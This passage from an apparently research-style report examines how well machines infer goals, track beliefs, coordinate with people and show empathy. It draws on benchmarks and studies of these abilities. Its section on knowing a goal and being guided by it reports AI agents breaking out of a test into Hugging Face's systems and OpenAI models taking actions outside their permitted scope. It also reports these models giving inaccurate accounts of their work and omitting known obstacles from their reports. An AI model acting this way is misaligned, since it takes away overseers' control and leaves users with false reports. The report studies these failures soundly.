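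This proof is the strongest formal case for a structural gap. It covers machines nobody has built yet, as any argument for a limit in principle must. More sensors wouldn't overcome this limit, because they would only record more behaviour, and the proof already assumes the program has a complete record of that. But the proof shows only that no machine can work out what people want from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, and a machine might start with more than that.

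### How people manage

The proof applies to people too, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. For example, anyone who hears Jim's story assumes that he would rather not race down an exit ramp and that drivers forget things. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's point that we can't work out how things ought to be solely from how they are.

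If a gap between people and machines remains, it would have to be that people have these assumptions and machines have no way to get them. The proof about reward functions therefore leads to a conclusion close to Norman's fundamental asymmetry hypothesis, which he based on accidents and conversations with engineers. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful than Norman. They think a few minimal assumptions might be enough for a program to infer the rest from data.

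But shared assumptions can be wrong. Everyone in an office can agree that a colleague who is always late doesn't care about the job, when he is late because he takes his father to dialysis every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine with one group's assumptions would probably misjudge members of the other, as a visitor might.

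### Learning the assumptions from text

A large language model may be able to pick up these assumptions without anyone listing them. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of explanations for why people did what they did: he forgot, she was too proud to ask, they thought the shop was still open. A model that has learned to predict such text will almost certainly explain Jim's acceleration as forgetfulness.

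Strictly speaking, the proof still applies, because writing is behaviour too. A model could predict every sentence people would ever write about Jim, and those sentences would still be compatible with any set of goals. They might come from a society whose members consistently say the opposite of what they want. We can rule this out only by assuming that people usually mean what they say about their goals and are usually right about them.

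But that assumption is short, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The proof shows that something has to come from outside the data, but it doesn't show that supplying it is difficult. Hand-written common sense failed partly because Cyc's staff had to add millions of statements. A developer, by contrast, might need only a few assumptions like this one to make use of everything people have written about one another.

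Still, the assumption is least reliable where people most need help. A smoker may say he wants to stop and then light a cigarette, and a machine has to weigh what he says against what he does. General knowledge of people also reveals little about an individual. A model may learn from novels that many drivers enjoy scenery, but not how long a delay Norman would accept for it.

### Asking instead of guessing

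In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed that a machine should stay uncertain about what a person wants and let the person teach it. One problem with the ordinary method is that a robot could infer from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, and then try to get coffee for itself. They solve this by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

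The other problem with the ordinary method is that it assumes people act as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less well than someone who explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is, and lets it ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game in which two players receive the same score. Only the human knows the reward function, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

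One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began by treating every split of value between the two items as equally likely would then know only that she prefers paperclips. Its best estimate of a paperclip's value would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips. But her preference is so slight that she would rather have 50 of each. She can convey this by making one of each herself:

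| She makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's work. If the robot took her choice as a sign of what she most wanted to make, it would get her preference slightly wrong but still do the right thing.

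A machine that keeps track of its uncertainty can also work out when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that its user would let it delete some old files, and a mistake would take her 100 minutes to fix. Deleting them without asking would take up 5 minutes of her time on average, so a one-minute question is worthwhile. If the assistant were equally sure about renaming a file, and a mistake would take her two minutes to fix, it should rename the file without asking.

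The proof still applies, since answers are behaviour too, and a person who wanted the opposite of everything she said would give the same answers as someone who meant them. But hardly anyone is seriously worried about such a person. A more ordinary uncertainty is whether Norman takes the scenic road because he loves the view or because lorries frighten him. If the scenic road is a mountain pass full of lorries, the two motives call for different routes, and asking him one question would probably reveal which he has.

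The game makes stronger assumptions about the human: she knows exactly what she wants, and it never changes. She and the robot start with the same view of which preferences are likely, and the best solutions require them to coordinate perfectly beforehand. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally, but it still treats her as having full information about her own objectives. People often discover what they want while talking about it, or change their minds. Norman's wife might not know, until he asks, whether she wants him to slow down or to turn back.

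### How well assistants keep up

Users leave their intentions unstated in fairly predictable ways. Someone who has asked about trains to Leeds on Friday, for example, may then write only "and back on Sunday?" *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) tests models on requests that omit something the user mentioned earlier, refer to it only by a word such as "it", or depend on a remark several turns back. It cites earlier research in which 80% of users asked follow-up questions and might change or omit part of the context.

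*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates sensitivity to what users mean from sensitivity to how they phrase it. Answers should agree when people ask for the same thing in different words, and differ when people ask for different things in similar words. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss failures to do this because they usually present each question in only one wording. In the study, models often responded to superficial differences in phrasing instead of recovering the intention.

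The closest of these tests to inverse reinforcement learning comes from *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026). Researchers gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families a human's plan and asked them to identify everything the human wanted. In one problem, the robot already knew that the human wanted one block on top of another. The models had to work out that she also wanted a third block on a fourth, and a fifth in her hand at the end. They had one attempt at each of 100 problems, and on average they got well under half completely right.

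This result shouldn't count too heavily against machines. None of the models came from the leading closed families, and a plan may not contain enough information to identify the person's goal. Someone who picks up a block may want to hold it, or may just be moving it out of the way.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of changing intentions. Laban had already shown that models do badly when users reveal a task piece by piece. The new study adds users who change their minds. A simulated user might ask for a restaurant in New York, then add that she is vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, and ask the assistant to book a table instead of finding a restaurant. Tack and colleagues call these three changes a reveal, a revision and a switch.

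The researchers built each conversation backwards, starting with a question from an existing test that had a known answer. They placed this question at the end and invented earlier requests that could plausibly have led to it. By the last turn, the user wants exactly what the original question asked for, so the researchers could check the answer in the usual way. Each conversation contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches. For four of the nine models, the table compares the percentage of correct answers when the model received the whole question at once with the percentage after these six changes.

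| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The maths results are striking because the problems are at primary-school level and the models solve nearly all of them in one go. Switches caused most of the drop in scores. GPT 5.5 scored 96% after two reveals and 97% after two revisions, but 87.5% after two switches.

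Three other models fell to 0% on programming. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, such as GPT 5.1, used up their 100 actions per turn, mostly by looking through files. The zeros therefore reflect poor use of those actions at least as much as a failure to understand the user.

Tack and colleagues also tried to distinguish losing track of what the user wants from failing to act on it. At the end of each turn in the maths conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% to 99% of the time after reveals and revisions, but 89% after one switch and 82% after two. In a different test, they restated the user's full current request to GPT 5.5 at every turn, so it didn't have to infer it. On database queries with switches, its score rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole question at once. So some of the loss seems to come from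 earlier requests remaining in the conversation, even when the model is given the current one.

The gap between 75% and 80% is only five questions out of 100, so it could be partly chance. Some of the search results are also odd. GPT 5.5 scored 46% when the user only revealed details and 57% when she also revised and switched, which should have been harder. The simulated users used rather uniform phrases. No people took the tests, and a human bookkeeper whose client changed her mind six times would make some mistakes too. The models lose accuracy when intentions change, but we can't tell from these results whether they lose more than a person would.

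### Knowing a goal and being guided by it

An estate agent may know that a couple wants a quiet flat and still show them a noisy one because it pays him a higher commission. Understanding them better wouldn't fix this. The problem can't arise in the cooperative game, because the rules give the robot the same score as the human. A developer has to train a system to share the user's goal, and training may instead produce one that represents the goal accurately but gives it too little weight.

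After its agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI also counted about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

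The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from the same model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, a better estimate of the permitted scope would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the limit.

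The next version did worse on OpenAI's own tests. On 28 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes gave inaccurate reports of what it had or hadn't done.

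The cause may have been an effort to fix the opposite fault, giving up too early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Managers have the same difficulty with new employees, some of whom ask about everything while others never ask.

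GPT-6.1 Astra may have misjudged what its users would permit, like a builder who takes down a garden wall because he is sure the owner won't mind. These reports don't establish that it knew what users wanted and disregarded it. Its inaccurate accounts of its work are harder to explain as misjudgement, since few users want a false account, unless the model had lost track of its own actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here in reverse, because people who see a model overstep can't tell from that behaviour alone whether it misread the goal or pursued a different one. The model's written reasoning may help, as it did for the institute, but only if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

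OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had held back the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The release suggests that OpenAI thought it could correct the fault in under two months, although the decision rested on its own judgement. The correction was incomplete. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A user who isn't told about an obstacle can't say what she would have wanted done about it.

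## Social skill: modelling, coordinating with and influencing other people

An assistant that reports on its work has to track what its user doesn't know. If it failed to open a file while she was at lunch, she comes back believing that everything went well, and a good report corrects that belief. This takes theory of mind, because the assistant has to distinguish what she believes from what happened. Psychologists test children for this ability with a short story.

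### Where Sally will look

In the *false-belief test*, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, somebody moves it to a box. A child taking the test must predict where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To pass, the child has to say "in the basket", answering from what Sally last saw rather than from where the marble is. Most three-year-olds say the box, but most five-year-olds pass.

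As Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a child could pass the Sally-Anne test by following the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without any idea that Sally has beliefs. The child also only watches Sally and never has to interact with her.

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. To rule out memorised answers, he tested the models on forty new false-belief stories, written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, someone finds a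 bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still said she would expect chocolate.

*ToMBench* (2024) likens this kind of success to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for a sign to stop tapping. A milder explanation for the mistake with the transparent bag is that a model trained only on text has never seen one, so it may misunderstand bags rather than beliefs.

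In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, including irony and hints. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of them but did badly on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. It tended to answer that the story didn't establish whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it usually answered correctly.

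### Mouldy crisps

GPT-4's trouble with faux pas suggests that a model can have the right information about somebody's mind and fail to use it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, which in this case are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

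| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

A model that scores 15% is consistently judging Mary by what the reader knows, not guessing. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote at some length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. Its answer didn't account for the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

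The wording may explain some of the low scores in the last column, because "reasonable" can mean reasonable given the facts. Gu and colleagues report that people answered more consistently, but the researchers had kept only stories on which three human annotators agreed, and that selection favours people.

The models did much better when reminded of their own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on what Mary would do, and from 25% to 84% on whether her behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o reached only 42% on the last question.

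Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether models are unable to apply what they know about a character or are able to but don't. They used three smaller models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters knew 99% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 29% of the time. Gu and colleagues had measured 88% and 39% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers run the test. A reminder raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 29% to 63%. With worked examples from the same kind of scenario, it reached 66%, but the model's accuracy at judging what was reasonable fell from 26% to 14%.

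So a good part of the gap comes from models not using information they can state when asked. Other failures seem to come from a lack of practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which beliefs are hard to track. GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories was close to chance, but further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. None of this suggests a fundamental limit, but an assistant that must be reminded to consider what its user knows is not much help to a user who doesn't realise she should remind it.

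### Finding out what someone thinks

The stories give the model all the information it needs, but Moore and colleagues built a game in which the player has to find it out. The player tries to persuade a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target initially prefers C and would choose B if it knew all the facts, but would choose A if it learned only two particular facts. The player therefore has to work out what the target knows and cares about, then disclose the right facts and withhold others.

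In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned. In the third, people used their own values. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded when they had to discover the target's knowledge and values, and when the researchers told them.

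| Target | Persuader | Had to find out | Already told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 was excellent against the program when it had the information it needed, but no better than chance when it had to find that information out. An older model had shown a similar weakness in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). People asked more questions than o3 and disclosed about half as many facts. Against human targets with assigned values, o3 asked almost nothing when it lacked the information but still won about half its games. People volunteer what they care about, and they may go along with a choice they lose nothing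 by.

The results with human targets come from small samples (the 94% is based on only 18 games), and the researchers excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't fit its values. Newer models may do better than o3, which dates from April 2025.

Machines have already caught up with people in games that show the opponent's behaviour every round. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. It did better than people in rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

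Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the opponent's choice before making its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people. The reminders in the Mary stories had a similar effect. But the same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher payoff doesn't prove that a model has predicted its opponent's choices correctly.

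### Sharing a kitchen with a stranger

Two people carrying plates through a narrow kitchen coordinate mostly without asking questions or stating beliefs. Researchers study this kind of coordination with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version in which the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it out and serve it. Both cooks get the same reward for every dish. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves.

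Researchers often train a game-playing program, or *agent*, by *self-play*, in which it plays with a copy of itself. DeepMind trained AlphaZero at chess this way, with the copy as an opponent, but in a cooperative game the copy is a partner. For example, two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. An agent that only ever cooks with its copy settles on one direction and never meets a cook who prefers the other, so when it is paired with a person who walks the opposite way, they block each other.

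In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) paired AI agents with a simple model that imitated human play. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves, but with the model they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, "though less strongly". The agents trained with the model seemed to do better mainly by adapting to what the person did.

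Since then, researchers have tried to give agents more varied practice partners. One method includes partners at different stages of training, so that the agent also meets clumsy cooks. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that this can still fail when a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes practising with partners who have such preferences, even when the preferences lower the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains partners to follow different conventions. In the ring kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human. Of the agents tested, only this paper's agent led to a higher score, though the difference was barely significant.

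Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. In November 2026, they reported results from 73 people who each played with six different agents. The new agent scored significantly higher with them than the other five, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either of the two test kitchens, whereas four of the other agents had.

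The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill, as a person cooking with a child might. In one situation it held an onion and could use either of two pots. With a well-trained partner, it preferred the nearer pot and left the partner to fill the other. With a weak partner, it preferred the pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

These comparisons show which agent people play best with, but not whether it is as good a partner as another person. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 human players, human-agent pairs generally scored lower than pairs of agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the players' experience. A high score can also hide poor teamwork. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking alone, so the score stayed level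 while people gradually learned to contribute more. Pairs of people had to develop a strategy from scratch, and their scores rose as they did.

The conventions that Carroll and colleagues identified resulted from a limit of the training method. Agents that practised only with copies of themselves had no reason to learn that other cooks behave differently. With a different kind of practice, agents have learned to expect these differences, at least in a small kitchen where they can see everything.

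### Champions and canvassers

Norman's critics could point to a more dramatic result. In a June 2026 preprint, since extended, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with very good human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

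The researchers tried hard to help the humans win. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, relative to control | AI's lead in points |
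|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, so it doesn't add up to quite the same AI total as the others.)

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

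The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

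The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text, which favours fast typists and excludes some advantages human persuaders can have elsewhere, such as seeing when a listener is about to leave or being a trusted friend.

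Even so, these results count against the claim that machines can't influence people. A tie with coached champions at human speed is impressive, and the full-speed AI did better. But the experiments measured whether people moved towards a position the researchers had assigned, not whether the conversation helped them do something they wanted. A salesman who talks a customer into an expensive boiler has influenced her, even if her old one only needed a new valve. To cooperate with her, he would have to find out what was wrong with the old boiler and perhaps lose the sale.

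Moore and colleagues' experiments provide quantitative evidence for the same distinction, since o3 persuaded human targets while asking very little about what they knew or wanted. The debate champions' defeat therefore shows that a machine can strongly influence people while being a poor partner, which doesn't contradict Norman's claim about partnership.

### Imitation and understanding

A sceptic can attribute language models' social successes to imitation, because the models learn from text full of explanations of what people do. Many stories describe someone looking for a thing where she left it, so a model can complete Sally's story without representing her as having a belief. On this view, more training would improve the imitation but never produce understanding. Ullman argued that a failure on an odd case should count for more than a high average, because the odd case reveals how the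 model gets its answers.

Moore and colleagues draw the distinction more precisely. Someone with *associative* theory of mind connects cues with behaviour, for example a marble left in a basket with a search of the basket. Someone with *causal* theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, and can therefore work out what would happen if one of them changed. Both kinds lead to the same answer about Sally, but they can lead to different results when somebody has to plan how to change another person's mind. Moore and colleagues think o3's failure against the program suggests the associative kind, though they accept that weak planning or an unhelpfully silent target might also explain it.

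The tests can't establish understanding in people either, which is a problem for the sceptic. A child can pass the Sally test by following a rule. In 2000, the psychologists Paul Bloom and Tim German argued for abandoning false-belief tasks as a test of theory of mind, because passing takes other abilities too and because theory of mind involves much more than passing. Human persuaders also failed in 71% of their games against the program when they had to discover its values, but we would attribute this to the difficulty of the game rather than conclude that they had no understanding of minds.

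We give people this benefit of the doubt because they resemble us and we have seen them cope in countless other situations. That is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to machines. Our confidence in people never came from the tests, so a machine's score on them can't settle the question either way. Sohail and colleagues make the related point that a person and a model may make identical choices by different processes.

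Understanding another person can mean having a model of them that works in unfamiliar situations and guides one's actions. Researchers can test for this kind of understanding, and language models have it unevenly. The claim that a machine could pass every such test and still lack understanding is a claim about a constitutive limit.

Researchers can also look inside a system, which is easier with a machine than with a child. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from the internal state of their cooking agent, and the estimates became more accurate as a game went on. In games with people, the same method gave estimates that loosely matched how much experience the players reported. The agent's model of its partner is crude, because it captures general skill and not what the partner intends to do next. But the agent can't have learned this model by imitating people, since it had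 practised only with other machines.

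## Empathy: recognising, sharing and caring about feelings

A cooking agent can serve more soup if it can tell a weak partner from a strong one, and nobody minds that it doesn't care how the partner feels. But a man who tells a colleague that his mother has died usually wants more than to have his feelings recognised. He may want the colleague to be sad too, or at least to care that he is sad. If he found out that the colleague had felt nothing and had looked up what to say, he might be hurt, even if the words had helped.

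Of the three kinds of empathy in Norman's mountain-road story, cognitive empathy, or recognising a feeling, is mostly about getting the answer right. If a nurse notices that a patient who jokes about his operation is terrified, it hardly matters how she worked it out. Machines still read faces and voices unreliably, but even sceptics expect them to do well at this. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, thought AI might soon match or surpass people at recognising emotions. But recognising a feeling doesn't guarantee kindness, since a con artist can be good at it too.

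Affective empathy means feeling something, so a system can't have it merely by acting empathetic. If a system feels nothing, its statement "my heart aches for you" is false, however well it suits the occasion. Most people in this debate assume that current systems feel nothing, but nobody has a test that could settle the question. ChatGPT tends to say that it can't share feelings as people do, but developers train assistants in how to describe themselves, so neither this disclaimer nor an expression of sympathy proves whether it feels anything. It is also unclear how often people need affective empathy from a helper, since a paramedic who shared every patient's panic would be worse at the job.

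Empathic concern is harder to classify, because "caring" covers both a feeling and a steady tendency to act for someone's good. A machine might have the tendency without the feeling. We could look for that tendency in cases where comforting someone differs from helping them. A woman who asks a friend about a mole on her shoulder may want to hear that it's nothing, but a friend who cares will tell her to see a doctor.

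### An argument from the bedside

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021), by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, makes the fullest case for a limit that no engineering could remove. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy but deny that it could ever provide clinical empathy, which they define as using one's own emotions as a guide to imagine what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient.

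They say this matters for treatment as well as manners. Patients often drop emotional hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and give the full story only when they sense the doctor has responded to the hint. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends a good deal on whether the doctor seems truly worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who felt their doctor was with them emotionally when they heard the diagnosis coped better and looked for treatment and support more actively.

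Montemayor and colleagues argue that a doctor achieves this by resonating with the patient's changes of mood, which directs her attention to what matters without her having to infer it. They cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that people don't discover they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. So it would be odd to suppose that we understand a sad friend by comparing his posture with ours and concluding that he is sad. They say a machine can only draw such conclusions.

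Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness. They say that empathising requires attention to the other person and a motive to help, but no special inner sensation. They think even a conscious machine built from chips would lack that attention and motive. Without the motive, a machine that responded well to a patient would do so by accident.

"By accident" seems wrong. A smoke alarm has no wish to save anyone, but it goes off in a fire because somebody designed it to. Similarly, if developers train a system to notice what worries patients, its successes aren't luck. Like Dreyfus's argument about skill, the claim that AI can only apply rules to cases describes hand-written programs better than trained networks.

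The medical evidence doesn't clearly support Montemayor and colleagues' conclusion either. They say themselves that the benefits require the *patient* to feel that someone is empathising, so a machine that gave patients this feeling might produce the same benefits. It might even be better at getting patients to disclose information, since some research has found that people reveal more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged.

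Montemayor and colleagues would reply that a patient who feels cared for by a machine has been deceived. They object to this even for people with dementia, who might well be happier for it. They compare a machine that patients know is a machine to a clever journal that helps people reflect on their feelings. They don't expect it to have the medical benefits of empathy, though they say researchers need to test this. Their medical claim would therefore be weakened by a trial in which informed patients disclosed as much, followed advice as faithfully and coped as well as they would with a human carer. But no trial could count against their claim that the machine isn't really empathising. They call this an in-principle obstacle, which this report classes as a constitutive limit.

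How much such a limit matters depends on the job. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring machines to feel as well would hold them to a stricter standard than we normally apply to doctors. According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), an assistant that helps with daily care may only have to be useful, whereas a patient in long-term therapy may need to sense that the therapist really wants to help.

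*Why care resists coding* adds that care comes from someone who is answerable for it. This is a reasonable objection to replacing nurses with chatbots, but hospitals could partly meet it by making a named clinician responsible for what the chatbot tells patients. The paper also ties its objections to how developers typically build and deploy medical AI today, which makes them less permanent than those of Montemayor and colleagues.

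### Empathy that costs nothing

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave two reasons why people value sympathetic words less once they learn that AI wrote them. They can no longer believe that anyone shares their pain or joy. They also know that the words required no sacrifice, whereas a person has limited time and emotional energy and gives them to those who matter.

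Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman would stay on the phone until two in the morning for 60% of her close friends and 5% of her acquaintances. If she does this for a caller who isn't sure where he stands with her, the odds that he is a close friend rise twelvefold. A chatbot would stay up for anybody, so the odds don't change, and he can't learn from its patience whether he matters to it. Improving its replies wouldn't change this, because everyone else would get the improved replies too.

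The philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that Perry makes the worth of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is valuable even to a child who doesn't recognise it. They also question whether empathy has to be scarce. In a 2022 study, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged probably wouldn't have felt cheated if they had known why.

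Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that the real test would be a personal AI that treats one user as more important than anyone else. Its attention would be exclusive, but the user would still learn nothing about herself from it, because she would know that the company would have supplied the same devotion to any other subscriber.

Their point about hugs is a stronger objection to the idea that effort gives empathy its value. Some people sympathise easily, and their friends don't value them less for it. Perry's newer version of the argument handles this better. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use empathy to predict closeness and future commitment. A friend who sympathises without effort may still visit you in hospital, so her sympathy can still help you predict her commitment. In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*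 (2026), Perry reported experiments that varied how much effort people put into telling a story and responding to it. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt.

This argument is about what people can infer from empathy. It leaves open whether a reply that reveals nothing about the relationship can still do some good. Rubin and colleagues, including Perry, treat that as an empirical question in their paper on therapy. They ask whether people can experience a reply as empathic when they know where it came from, and whether this affects how well treatment works. They expect the answer to depend on what the patient needs. Someone who wants exercises for managing panic attacks may do well with a program, but most people who ring a crisis line mainly want somebody to talk to.

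### The case for judging by results

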